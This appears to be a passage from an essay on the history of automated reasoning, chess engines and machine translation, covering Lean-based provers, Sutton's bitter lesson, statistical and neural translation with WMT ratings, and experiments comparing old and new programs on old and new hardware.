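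Several other old procedures survive as Lean commands. Applying a theorem to a goal leaves the theorem's conditions as new goals, as the Logic Theorist did when it worked backwards. The tauto command breaks down formulas built with "and", "or" and "implies" much as Wang's program did. The bv_decide command sends a propositional formula to a CDCL solver and checks the proof it returns, so an error in the solver cannot lead to a false theorem.

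Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, described in *Nature* in 2025, finds proofs by a method based on AlphaZero's. The remaining goals correspond to a chess position, Lean commands to moves, and a complete proof to a win. Its network proposes commands and estimates how much of the proof is left. If a command leaves several goals, the program must prove all of them, so it scores the position by the hardest one. This is like minimax, with the hardest goal in place of the opponent's best reply. AlphaProof was trained on about 80 million Lean statements, which a language model had produced from roughly a million problems written in ordinary language.

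Other systems write longer pieces of proof at once. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and ByteDance's Seed-Prover, both from 2025, break a theorem into smaller ones and prove these separately. Seed-Prover also revises its attempts using Lean's error messages.

However, models can also find hard proofs without Lean. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the Mathematical Olympiad in ordinary prose. OpenAI's agents likewise found their Navier–Stokes proof without using formal logic to guide the search. Another model then wrote the proof in Lean and checked it, which gave people a reason to trust it.

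These systems therefore support only part of each side's case in the dispute between Wang and the makers of the Logic Theorist. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that a program can find proofs by making good guesses without a guarantee of success. But they expected people to write the rules for guessing after studying how humans solve problems, whereas a language model learns them from text and practice. Wang was right that an efficient algorithm is better wherever one exists, as SAT solvers and commands such as omega show. His idea of building up from logic with increasingly effective strategies led to Vampire and E, but these programs did not solve the prize problems.

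### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He meant chiefly search and learning. In his account, researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first, but as computers get cheaper, simpler methods that can use the additional power overtake those programs. Chess was one of his examples.

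AlphaZero fits the argument very well, since its designers gave it the rules of chess and almost nothing else, and so does the replacement of Stockfish's hand-written formula. Stockfish's search fits less well because it contains dozens of rules that people devised for chess. For example, the test for positions too bad to be worth a full search includes constants such as 461 and 315. Developers use computing power to select these rules, by playing tens of thousands of games with and without a proposed change, but people still think of most of the changes. Stockfish is stronger than Leela, whose design is more general.

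SAT solvers use search, and they are general in that the same program can work on chip designs and timetables. But faster computers alone would not have made them as strong as they are now. On the pigeonhole formulas, for example, more computing power helps little but counting does help, and Fichte and colleagues point out that some solvers now use a rule based on counting.

Exact proof checking is the hardest case for Sutton's argument. Lean's core does not learn, and a faster computer would not make it more reliable. Replacing it with a learned checker would make proof checking worse. A checker that was wrong about one line in a million would be wrong about some 17 lines of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a single bad line can ruin a proof. Lean also depends on the human knowledge in Mathlib, which contains more than a million lines of definitions and theorems that people have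 written out by hand.

Sutton could answer that a proof checker is like the rules of chess. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of the rules, and nobody counts that against the lesson, because the rules contain no guidance on which moves are good. Lean's rules similarly contain no guidance on how to find a proof. They also make more computing power useful, since a program can learn from millions of attempts when a checker reliably marks each one right or wrong. I think this answer works for Lean's core but less well for Mathlib, because a library of proved theorems does help a program find new proofs.

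### The fate of each component

| Component | Origin | Current form | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha–beta search | Programs of the late 1950s | Stockfish's search | Kept |
| Searching until the position is quiet | Shannon, 1950; Turing, 1952 | The last stage of Stockfish's search | Kept |
| Searching plausible moves only | Shannon, 1950; Bernstein, 1957 | Stockfish's shallower searches and skipped moves; AlphaZero's move probabilities | Changed |
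| Stored positions | Samuel, 1959 | Stockfish's table for the current game | Changed |
| Hand-written evaluation formula | Shannon, 1950 | Stockfish's neural network | Changed |
| Evaluation learned in self-play | Samuel, 1959 | AlphaZero and Leela, and Stockfish through Leela's scores | Dropped and later revived |
| Separate goals for choosing chess moves | Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958 | A single score for each position | Replaced |
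| Working backwards from the theorem | Logic Theorist, 1956 | Lean commands that turn a goal into smaller goals | Kept |
| Hand-written rules for choosing proof steps | Logic Theorist, 1956 | Language models, in systems such as AlphaProof and Seed-Prover | Replaced |
| Taking connectives apart | Wang, 1958 | Lean's tauto, for small steps | Kept |
| Multiplying out formulas | Gilmore, about 1960 | DPLL, then CDCL | Replaced |
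| Combining clauses to cancel a letter | Davis and Putnam, 1960 | Clause learning in SAT solvers | Dropped and later revived |
| Guessing truth values and following the consequences | DPLL, 1962 | CDCL solvers | Kept |
| Backtracking one guess at a time | DPLL, 1962 | Jumping back to the guess that matters | Changed |
| Trying objects in a fixed order | Gilmore, about 1960; Davis and Putnam, 1960 | Matching expressions, in Vampire and E | Replaced |
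| Diagram with coordinates | Gelernter, about 1959 | AlphaGeometry's check on the conditions of its rules | Changed |
| Machine checking of outlined proofs | Wang's proposal, 1960 | Lean, which uses a richer logic | Changed |

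## What replaced the rules in working translation systems

The Georgetown–IBM rules applied a small part of one idea from Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum. Weaver suggested four ways to get beyond word-for-word translation. Three of them anticipated much of what came later: using neighbouring words to settle a word's meaning, treating a foreign text as a message in code, and looking for structures common to all languages. The fourth relied on a theorem about what networks of idealized nerve cells can deduce, which Weaver took to mean that a computer could handle at least the logical part of language.

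### Weaver's ideas and which came first

Weaver took the code-breaking idea from a wartime story. A mathematician enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words, and a colleague who knew no Turkish recovered it by the next day without knowing what language it was in. Weaver guessed that the colleague had used the frequencies of letters and their combinations, and inferred that languages share some statistical properties. In 1947 he wrote to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, that he saw a Russian article as "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for any mechanical scheme to be very promising.

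The story is weaker support than it seems. Hutchins explains in *Fifty Years of the Computer and Translation* that the colleague relied on English letter frequencies, which happened to match those of simplified Turkish. The text the colleague recovered was also still in Turkish, so someone would have had to translate it.

Researchers first tried using neighbouring words to work out what an ambiguous word meant, because this needed only a dictionary and some rules. In 1950 Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation found that seeing one or two words on each side of an ambiguous word helped people almost as much as seeing the whole sentence. Weaver thought a computer could manage the four million two-word combinations of a 2,000-word vocabulary, but the same vocabulary gives 3.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> five-word combinations, which is far too many to list.

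To explain the idea of common structures, Warren Weaver compared languages to tall towers whose occupants shout across to one another, when they would do better to go down to a basement that all the towers share. Groups in Cambridge and Grenoble began work on an intermediate language of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s. Direct translation among ten languages takes 90 programs, one for each direction, while translation through an intermediate language takes only 20, ten into it and ten out of it. But the Grenoble group's Russian–French system analysed each sentence in stages, and if one stage failed, the system produced no translation.

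The code-breaking approach to translation became practical only about 40 years after 1949. It required millions of sentences in two languages, in a form a computer could read, and in 1949 there were none.

### SYSTRAN's long service

Meanwhile, rule-based systems went into daily use. Peter Toma, who had worked on Georgetown's programs, founded a company in California in 1968 to develop SYSTRAN. The US Air Force adopted it for Russian in 1970, replacing the system that used Gilbert King's photoscopic disk. NASA used it to prepare for the joint American–Soviet space flight of 1975, and the European Commission used it from 1976 until 2010.

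SYSTRAN looked up every word and then went through the sentence several times. One pass determined whether an ambiguous form was a noun or a verb, and later ones found the clauses, subjects and objects. After these passes, the program chose English words and put them in order. This was a much larger version of the staged analysis Georgetown had worked on after 1956, with dictionaries that also held whole expressions. Users could add the vocabulary of their own subject, which is one reason the system lasted.

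SYSTRAN reached the general public in 1997, when the search engine AltaVista offered it free under the name Babel Fish. Google also used it until 2007.

### METEO and the advantages of a narrow subject

In 1977 the Canadian government began using METEO, a program by a group at the University of Montreal, to translate weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasters write in clipped phrases such as "Mainly sunny today. Highs near 20." They use no questions and hardly any pronouns or full verbs. METEO's dictionary needed only about 1,500 entries, many of them place names, and its rules described a few patterns, such as a weather condition followed by a time.

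A narrow subject also removes most of the ambiguity. In a weather forecast, "heavy" describes rain or snow, never a suitcase or a responsibility. If each word in a ten-word sentence has three possible translations, there are 59,049 combinations to choose from, but there are only three if just one word is ambiguous.

METEO left any sentence it could not analyse to a human translator, so an unusual sentence took longer to translate but rarely came out as nonsense. The government used it until 2001, and in its later years translators had to correct only a few sentences in every hundred. Translators were glad to be rid of the work, which was so dull that few had stayed in the job for long.

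The Montreal group then tried aircraft maintenance manuals, which are full of phrases like "hydraulic pump pressure line filter". A translator into French has to work out how these nouns are related, which takes knowledge of the machinery. Corrected machine translations cost more than human ones, and the government ended the project in 1981. Weaver and Dostert were right that rules would work best on technical subjects, but the subject had to be far narrower than either had in mind.

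### IBM's statistical method

In the late 1980s, Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM returned to the code-breaking idea. They had worked on speech recognition, where a program has to guess which words produced a sound. They treated translation the same way, as if each French sentence had originally been written in English and the program had to find the most likely English sentence behind it.

For a French sentence *f*, it chose the English sentence *e* that maximises P(*e*) × P(*f*|*e*). The first factor is the probability that someone would write *e* in English at all. The second is the probability that *e* would become *f* in French. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem:

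P(*e*|*f*) = P(*e*) × P(*f*|*e*) ÷ P(*f*)

P(*f*) is the same for every English candidate, so it cannot affect the choice and the program can ignore it.

Suppose *f* is *Il fait froid*, literally "It makes cold", and there are two candidates. The numbers here are invented.

| English candidate *e* | P(*e*) | P(*f* given *e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| It makes cold | 0.0000001 | 0.02 | 0.000000002 |
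| It is cold | 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.00000004 |

*Fait* usually means "makes", so the second factor favours the literal translation by five to one. But English speakers write "It is cold" 100 times as often as the literal version, so the correct translation scores 20 times higher overall. The program can therefore choose it without a rule about French weather expressions.

Brown's group estimated P(*e*) by counting short sequences of words in English text. P(*f*|*e*) was harder, because nobody had marked which French word translated which English word. The program worked this out by repeated guessing. Take two pairs of phrases, "the house" with *la maison* and "the flower" with *la fleur*:

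1. At first every pairing within a phrase is equally likely, so *la* could translate "the" or "house".
2. The program adds up the possible pairings. "The" occurs with *la* twice and with *maison* and *fleur* once each, so it now gives *la* a probability of 50% as the translation of "the", and the other two 25% each.
3. *Maison* is now a less likely partner for "the", and therefore a more likely one for "house". After a second round, *la* has risen to 60% for "the" and *maison* to 57% for "house".

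With more rounds, both figures approach 100%. For real data, the group extracted about three million pairs of sentences from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. The program learned that the French for "hear" is almost always *bravo*, because members shout "Hear, hear!" and the French record prints "Bravo!" That translation is wrong nearly everywhere outside parliament, so the method depended heavily on where its texts came from.

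In an early test in 1990, with a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, the program translated only 35 of 73 French sentences acceptably, and 27 of its translations were ungrammatical. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier paper had written that experts had recognized by 1950 that Weaver's statistical approach was mistaken, and that "the crude force of computers is not science".

Developers could improve a statistical system by adding text, without hiring linguists for each language. Around 2000, researchers began to build systems that translated phrases instead of single words, so that a program could learn *fait froid* as a whole. Google introduced a statistical system in 2006 and replaced SYSTRAN with its own system the next year.

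### How neural translation works

In 2014 several groups showed that a single neural network could do the whole task of translation. Most current systems first divide a sentence into words or parts of words and give each a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At first, "fast" has the same list in every sentence. The network then adds information from the other words to each list, a step called attention.

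Suppose, for simplicity, that each word is represented by only two numbers, the first for speed and the second for being fixed in place. "Fast" starts as (0.5, 0.5) and "held" as (0, 1). In "The rope held fast", the network might give "held" a weight of 60% and "fast" 40%. The new list for "fast" is then (0.2, 0.8), which is much closer to "fixed". A real network repeats this in dozens of layers and learns the weights itself, and its numbers have no such neat labels. This is a changed form of Weaver's idea about neighbouring words. Nobody has to set in advance how many neighbours matter, and the program can take account of a word several pages away.

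The network writes the translation one piece at a time. When translating *Il fait froid*, for example, it writes "It" and then calculates a probability for every piece in its vocabulary, perhaps 90% for "is" and 1% for "makes". It adds one of the most likely pieces, here "is", and repeats the calculation with "It is" as the beginning, continuing until it adds a marker for the end. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives P(*e*|*f*) directly, so the network doesn't need IBM's two separate factors.

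Training starts with random weights and a set of human translations. If the network gives the translator's next word a probability of 20%, its penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 90%, the penalty is about 0.1. After each batch of examples, the training program changes all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. The network gets a higher penalty whenever it puts a French adjective in the wrong gender, so it learns agreement without anyone stating the rule. It learns vocabulary from the same examples, so it needs no hand-written dictionary.

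A large language model learns in the same way to continue ordinary text, most of it in one language. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, including requests to translate.

Google switched to neural translation for Chinese to English in September 2016, and by November it was using the method between English and eight other languages, including Chinese. Google reported that the neural system made about 60% fewer errors than its statistical system on simple, isolated sentences. SYSTRAN announced a neural system the same autumn.

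Google also found some support for Weaver's idea that languages share a common base. It trained one network on Japanese and Korean text, each paired only with English, and the network could then translate between Japanese and Korean. The network must have represented some of the meaning independently of the language, in a form nobody had designed.

### The claim of human parity in 2018

In March 2018, researchers at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for machine and human translations of a test set. Their system met this definition on a set of news sentences from 2017.

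Samuel Läubli and colleagues were one of two groups that re-examined the translations that year. They asked professional translators to compare the machine's version with a human one. When the translators saw single sentences, they judged the machine's version more accurate 50% of the time and the human's 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw whole articles, they judged the human version more accurate 52% of the time and the machine's 37%. Some errors can't be seen in a single sentence, such as the system's translating the name of one app in several different ways within an article. The translators found the human version more fluent in both conditions.

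Antonio Toral and colleagues pointed out that about half of the Chinese sentences had been translated from English. Such sentences tend to be simpler and closer to English. For the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were clearly better.

The Microsoft researchers had stated their definition of "human parity" openly, and their result was correct by that definition. But the phrase suggests that a machine can replace a translator, and the test had removed most of the context in which a translator's advantage shows. The definition also made parity easier to reach with careless or few raters, because a significant difference is then harder to find.

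More recent claims need the same care. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine translations now beat a human reference translation on accuracy, but also that different rating methods rank the systems differently.

### Ratings from 2025

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs the main annual comparison of machine translation systems. By 2024 its test had become too easy. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), the best system for each language almost always scored at least 90 out of 100.

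The organizers therefore made the 2025 test harder (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). They used a program that predicts from the original text how hard it will be to translate, and kept the most difficult news, social media threads and transcripts of online videos. They also included fiction. Sixty systems took part, and people rated the translations for 16 language pairs. For most of these, a rater saw the paragraphs of a document together, whereas Carroll's raters in 1966 had seen isolated sentences. The rater marked each error as minor or major, and then gave each paragraph a score from 0 to 100.

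The table shows the top entry's score for some of the languages. In some cases that entry was a human translation, so the scores reflect the difficulty of the texts more than the quality of the machine translations.

| From English into | Fiction | Social media | News | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 98.4 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 86.3 |
| Ukrainian | 95.2 | 90.2 | 91.2 | 87.2 |
| Estonian | 96.8 | 88.9 | 83.0 | 71.0 |
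| Egyptian Arabic | 88.4 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 80.8 |
| Maasai | 17.5 | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.7 |

Speech was the hardest overall, probably because the automatic transcripts contained mistakes. Fiction was the easiest, which would have surprised Weaver. But the English fiction was two chapters of one amateur story, and the organizers had not selected it for difficulty. Kocmi and colleagues add that raters who look for errors may give high marks to an error-free translation that loses the author's style.

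Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than the other models in 14 of the 16 language pairs. Human translations were in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. In Icelandic the human translation beat Gemini by 20 points, while in Serbian it came in the fourth group. The human results varied partly because different agencies worked on different languages. The very low scores for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, are uncertain because the four raters hardly agreed.

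SYSTRAN entered too, with a system built on a language model called EuroLLM. Its best placing was between 13th and 16th, in Japanese.

### Ratings from 2026

For 2026 the organizers expanded the human ratings to 23 language pairs and 48 systems. Diptesh Kanojia and colleagues recalculated the results for 16 of these pairs in *In the Blind* (2026) and found that human translation from scratch had the highest average. The six strongest systems were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and four entries from research teams, including one from the University of Amsterdam. In the Amsterdam system, a language model writes a translation, revises it several times, then compares the versions in pairs and votes for the best (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, 2026).

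The human translators' lead is less certain than a ranking suggests, because only six of the 16 language pairs had human translations and raters did not score every entry on the same texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those with a video or screenshot. Human translators working from scratch scored about 83 on speech and 84 on everything else, so speech seems to be a particular weakness of the machines.

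Kanojia's group had also entered its own translations, using automatic scores to choose among the outputs of several models. These were as good as the human translations on text from software but 14 points worse on speech, largely because a weak model had often received the best scores. For one film dialogue that was supposed to be translated into Kazakh, the version with the best scores was in fluent Russian.

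Automatic scores are nevertheless the only ones available for the newest models. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November report by the Chinese company Tencent on its own translation models, uses two language models to judge translations of the 2026 texts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash came first with 92.6, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 89.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 89.2. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also one of the judges, and its lead over the next model disappeared under a different judge. There is stronger evidence that models translate better when they reason first. Without reasoning, DeepSeek's score was 83.7.

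### Where rules, glossaries and post-editing remain

Hand-written rules still make sense for a language with too little text to train a model on. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a rule-based system for Northern Sámi, a language of northern Scandinavia. Its developer combined existing dictionaries and adapted existing rules.

Elsewhere, rules mostly check what a neural system has produced. Kanojia's group, for instance, added a program that identifies the language of each translation and lowers the score of any in the wrong language. This check rejected the Russian version of the film dialogue, and a Kazakh one replaced it. Rules also check translations of video games, whose text contains codes that stand for a player's name or the colour of a word. According to *Hy-MT3*, one damaged code can break the game.

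Glossaries are still used, now as part of the instructions to a language model. A company may insist on one translation for a product's name, however good the alternatives are. WMT (2026) announced that its 2026 test would supply glossaries with some texts and count any failure to follow the instructions as a translation error. These glossaries descend from the printed ones that helped translators at Mannheim in the 1960s, but the machine now writes the sentence and the glossary limits its choice of words.

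Post-editing remains because even good systems make mistakes that readers cannot detect without the original. When Tencent examined 5,000 real-world translations by its previous model, it found accuracy errors in 56% of them and something missing or added in 21%. The new model reduced omissions and additions by 74%, which still leaves them in about 5.5% of translations.

The organizers in 2026 encouraged their human translators to start from machine output. Human raters ranked these post-edited translations eighth, behind six of the competing systems, when every passage counted equally, and second when every document did. An automatic judge described in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) instead ranked post-edited translations above every other entry and human translation from scratch in the middle of the field. One explanation its developers suggest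 is that such judges give higher scores to translations that stay close to the structure of the original. The human ratings make that more plausible.

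## Old programs on new computers, and new programs on old ones

Programs for all three tasks improved while computers became millions of times faster, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better methods. The most direct test is to run an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one. The old program's gain on the new computer is the effect of hardware alone, and the new program's lead over the old one on the old computer is the effect of software alone.

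These two effects may not add up to the whole improvement, because programmers write for the computers they have. The AI researcher Paul Christiano therefore divided progress in chess into three parts in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021): better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments to separate them:

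1. Run the old program on its usual computer, and find out how little computing the new program needs to beat it.
2. Run the new program on its usual computer, and find out how much computing the old program needs to compete with it.

Suppose the new program needs only 1% of the old computer's power in the first experiment, while the old program needs 10,000 times the new computer's power in the second. The new software is then worth a 100-fold increase in speed at the old standard of play and a 10,000-fold increase at the new one, so part of its advantage comes from being adapted to faster machines.

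### The Logic Theorist runs again

In March 2026 Shrager reported running the Logic Theorist on a modern computer, using the code Stefferud had published in 1963. It tried 23 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* and proved 16. The run took a few seconds, and Shrager thinks the JOHNNIAC would probably have needed hours. The program had a limit of 20,000 cycles per theorem, where a cycle is one step in the programming language. Once it passed the limit, it could finish what it was doing but could not start another subproblem.

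Stefferud's program differs from the one Newell and Simon described in 1956. It has about 3,000 lines, compared with about 300 instructions in the 1956 design, partly because it can assemble and print its proofs. It also has separate methods for rewriting a formula by a definition, whereas the 1956 program did this automatically whenever it compared two formulas. The version that ran on the JOHNNIAC differed from both.

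Stefferud's version also contains a logical mistake, which David Moews and Shrager described in November 2026. Forward chaining should combine "A implies B" with "B implies C" to give "A implies C". Stefferud's code also allows other connectives in place of the first "implies", which is valid for "or" but not for "if and only if".

At least two of the 16 proofs, those of *2.13 and *4.25, depend on this mistake. To prove *4.25, "P if and only if (P or P)", the program chained "P if and only if P" with "P implies (P or P)". The theorem is true, but the same step would lead from "P implies (P or Q)" to "P if and only if (P or Q)", which is false when Q is true and P is not.

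Moews also reconstructed the 1956 program, which had probably never run on a computer before. He worked from the instructions printed in a July 1956 RAND report, and had to supply several operations that Newell and Simon used without defining. One bug made the program run forever because it tried to replace a letter with a formula containing the same letter. If p becomes "p or q", the result contains another p to replace, so the replacement never ends. The program could detect that it had found a proof but had no way to print it, so Moews added a way to do so.

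He then gave the 1956 and 1963 programs the same 52 theorems that the JOHNNIAC had tried. In each test the program could use all the earlier theorems, including any it had failed to prove.

| Version | Computer | Correct proofs out of 52 | Limits on each search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 design | Modern | 40 | 50 attempts at substitution |
| JOHNNIAC version | JOHNNIAC | 38 | Time and memory |
| 1963 version | Modern, imitating an IBM 7094 | 33, and 2 doubtful ones | 50 attempts at substitution, 50 subproblems and 200,000 cycles |

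The 1956 program did worse than the hand simulations had suggested. Its 12 failures included *2.31, which the JOHNNIAC version had also failed to prove. Its two extra successes do not show that it was better than the JOHNNIAC version, because Moews had repaired it and the limits were different.

These scores also don't show how much a modern computer could help, because the limits stopped the programs long before they had used its power. The only evidence about a higher limit comes from the 1963 version, which had a limit of 20,000 cycles per theorem in March and 200,000 in November. Of the 16 theorems in both tests, the program failed to prove three in March, and it proved two of those, *2.14 and *2.21, in November. The higher limit may be the reason, but Moews also used a different interpreter and allowed different starting theorems. Moews and Shrager do not report a run of the 1956 program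 with a higher limit, but Moews has published the code, so anyone can try one.

A faster computer would not have helped the Logic Theorist prove *2.13, the theorem its makers knew it could never prove. The 1963 version produced a proof only because its chaining rule was faulty. Wang's program, described in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics*, proved the theorem on an IBM 704, so the Logic Theorist needed a better method.

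### SAT solvers twenty years apart

In 2020, Fichte and colleagues tested old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 megahertz, and the new one was a 2019 machine with Intel Xeon processors. Each solver had up to 15 minutes for each of 200 formulas. The table shows how many formulas each one solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
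|---|---|---|
| Grasp, 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff, 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege, 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose, 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL, 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat, 2019 | 77 | 195 |

On average, the new solvers solved 94 formulas on the old computer and the old solvers solved 80 on the new one, which gives software a slight advantage. But together, the three new solvers solved 124 different formulas on the old computer, and the old solvers also solved 124 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have been at least as important as better hardware.

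How much of the improvement is due to hardware depends on whether one changes the computer or the solvers first. The old solvers averaged 53 on the old computer and the new ones 191 on the new computer, an improvement of 138. Changing only the computer adds 27, and changing only the solvers adds 41. The other 70, about half the total, appear only when both change. Hardware therefore accounts for 20% of the improvement if one changes the computer first, and 70% if one changes the solvers first.

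MapleSat won a solver competition in 2019 and was the best of the six solvers on the new computer, but on the old computer it solved fewer formulas than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. Grasp solved only three more formulas on the new computer than on the old one, though the machines were 20 years apart.

All six solvers learn from dead ends, so none represents the methods of the 1960s. Fichte and colleagues also tested DPLL and CDCL solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in the same plain style, without tricks for particular hardware. They ran each solver with and without another of his programs, which simplifies a formula before the search begins.

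| Knuth's solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| DPLL | 6 | 4 |
| DPLL with simplification | 4 | 45 |
| CDCL | 31 | 98 |
| CDCL with simplification | 31 | 104 |

Without simplification, DPLL gained nothing from the new computer, while CDCL solved 31 formulas even on the old one. Clause learning clearly helped more here than 20 years of hardware improvements. With simplification, DPLL on the new computer solved 45 formulas, compared with 31 for CDCL on the old one. A faster computer can therefore make an old method much more useful when the method includes a newer component.

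Each solver could use only 512 megabytes of memory and one processor core, so the new computer could not use its full power. However, developers had often used this set of formulas to tune their solvers, which may have helped the newer ones. The result also depends on which formulas are used. Fichte and colleagues rejected a set from the early 1990s because Glucose solved nearly all of it in under a second per formula. On formulas that easy, an old solver might have needed only a faster computer to catch up.

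### Stockfish on simulated old computers

The chess experiments come from posts on the online forum LessWrong. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimates how well a modern program would play on an old computer. A "hardware overhang" exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Hippke chose Stockfish 8, a 2016 program that still scored positions with a hand-written formula. He estimated that it would play at Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz Intel 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997.

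Hippke simulated slower computers, including a 486, by limiting how many positions Stockfish could examine. For example, a modern computer that examines 7.8 million positions a second needs 2.24 seconds to examine the 17.5 million positions that an older machine would examine in 22.5 seconds. Halving the time simulates a computer half as fast. However, Stockfish had the same amount of memory throughout, much more than a real 486 would have had.

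He repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), playing each version of Stockfish against one with half as much time. This table shows some of the ratings he calculated.

| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | – |
| 1.1 million | 3,205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2,977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 175 |
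| 17,000 | 2,439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 335 |

Doubling a computer's speed can therefore add more than 300 points if the computer is slow, but adds about 14 if it is fast. Another program, Houdini 3, also gained less from each successive doubling, though its gains fell off later.

This time Hippke matched the results to years using the speeds Stockfish actually reached on old processors. That moved the date for Kasparov's level from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary programs on desktop computers didn't reach that level until about 2006, so better software gave roughly the same gain as ten years of hardware improvements.

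The new date is also uncertain, and may be too late. Stockfish 8 needs to examine about 80,000 positions a move to reach Kasparov's level, by interpolation in the table. Hippke lists a 1995 Pentium that examined 6,200 positions a second, so it would need 13 seconds a move. A 1989 processor on the same list would need about 80 seconds, still less than the average of three minutes a move that the players had in 1997. Hippke warns that the speeds could be wrong by a factor of a few for computers from before 2000. He also had to assume that ratings from games between programs apply to humans.

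Testing an old program on a new computer proved harder than the reverse. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested Rebel 6, from a series that had won a world computer chess championship in 1992. Rebel lost all 1,000 games against a then-current version of Stockfish. A modern computer was not enough to make Rebel competitive, but because it lost every game, the match could not measure how far behind it was.

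Hippke therefore compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast between those years. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13, so it would have lost even on the newer processor. The eightfold speedup gave Stockfish 3 another 189 rating points. Stockfish 13's lead was 379 points on a list that includes many programs, or 631 in games between versions of Stockfish. Hippke divided 189 by each lead and credited hardware with 30% to 50% of the progress and software with the rest.

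That calculation probably understates software's share. Both leads are between versions on equal hardware, so they measure the effect of software alone. Adding the gain from hardware to each lead gives the total improvement, so software's share is 67% (379 out of 568) or 77% (631 out of 820). Counting in doublings of speed gives a similar share, about 63%, because software was worth five doublings and hardware three.

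All these games were played with 30 seconds or less for the whole game. Hippke expected longer games to give a similar result but did not test this. The number of rating points could well be different, since extra time helps a program less when it already has plenty.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives hardware a larger role. It attributes 49% to 94% of the improvement in five fields, including chess and Go, to computing power, and finds that steady improvement required exponential growth in it. The disagreement is partly about how to classify software that works well only on fast computers. As the SAT results show, it can count as progress in software or as a benefit of hardware.

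### How far the results apply to the 1950s

Only the Logic Theorist tests used a program from the 1950s. The chess programs date from the 1990s or later, and the SAT solvers from 1996 or later, when programmers had had more than 30 years to improve DPLL. The shares for these periods may not apply to earlier ones, especially in chess, where the benefit of a faster computer depends so much on how fast it was to begin with.

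Hippke's figures suggest that better software alone would not have fulfilled Simon's chess prediction. Bernstein's program examined about six positions a second on an IBM 704 in 1958. At that speed, Stockfish 8 would have taken 3.7 hours a move to examine the 80,000 positions it needs to match Kasparov, or about six days for a 40-move game. This is a generous estimate, because the IBM 704 had far too little memory for Stockfish, and Stockfish does more work on each position than Bernstein's program did.

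Better hardware alone might have done more for chess than for logic. Hippke attributes Deep Blue's strength to computing power and describes its algorithms as simple by today's standards, though they were simple only by those standards. None of these experiments ran Bernstein's program or the Los Alamos program on a modern computer, so they do not show how strong either would be.

Another reason a new program on an old computer gives software too much credit is that people needed fast computers to develop the program. Stockfish's developers rely on test games, and a test of 60,000 one-minute games takes about six weeks on one processor core. On a computer a thousand times slower, games of the same quality would take more than a century. Even if Stockfish 8 could have played on a desktop computer in 1994, no one could have developed it the same way on the computers of that time.

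Neural networks depend even more on recent hardware. Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much computing as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000 on a simulated 1990s processor, not counting the computing needed to train its network. An older machine might not have had enough memory to run that network.

### Why translation needs a different experiment

Fichte and colleagues hoped that others would repeat their experiment with other kinds of solvers, and Hippke suggested speech and image recognition. Even without an experiment, it is clear that a faster computer would not improve the translations of the rule-based Georgetown–IBM program. The program took about 60,000 operations per sentence. A processor core that completes three billion operations a second would finish in 20 microseconds, but the output would be the same because the program did not search for better translations.

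A current system cannot run on an IBM 701. Even a neural network with a million weights would not fit on the machine's drums, and people now use much larger networks.

Later systems also improved because they had more text to learn from, so an experiment on translation would have to vary the text as well as the program and the computer. Researchers could train IBM's statistical method from around 1990 on today's texts, and train a neural network on only the three million sentence pairs that Brown's group had. If the old method improved greatly with more text, or the neural network did badly with less, then part of the apparent progress in methods would be due to the growth of digital text.
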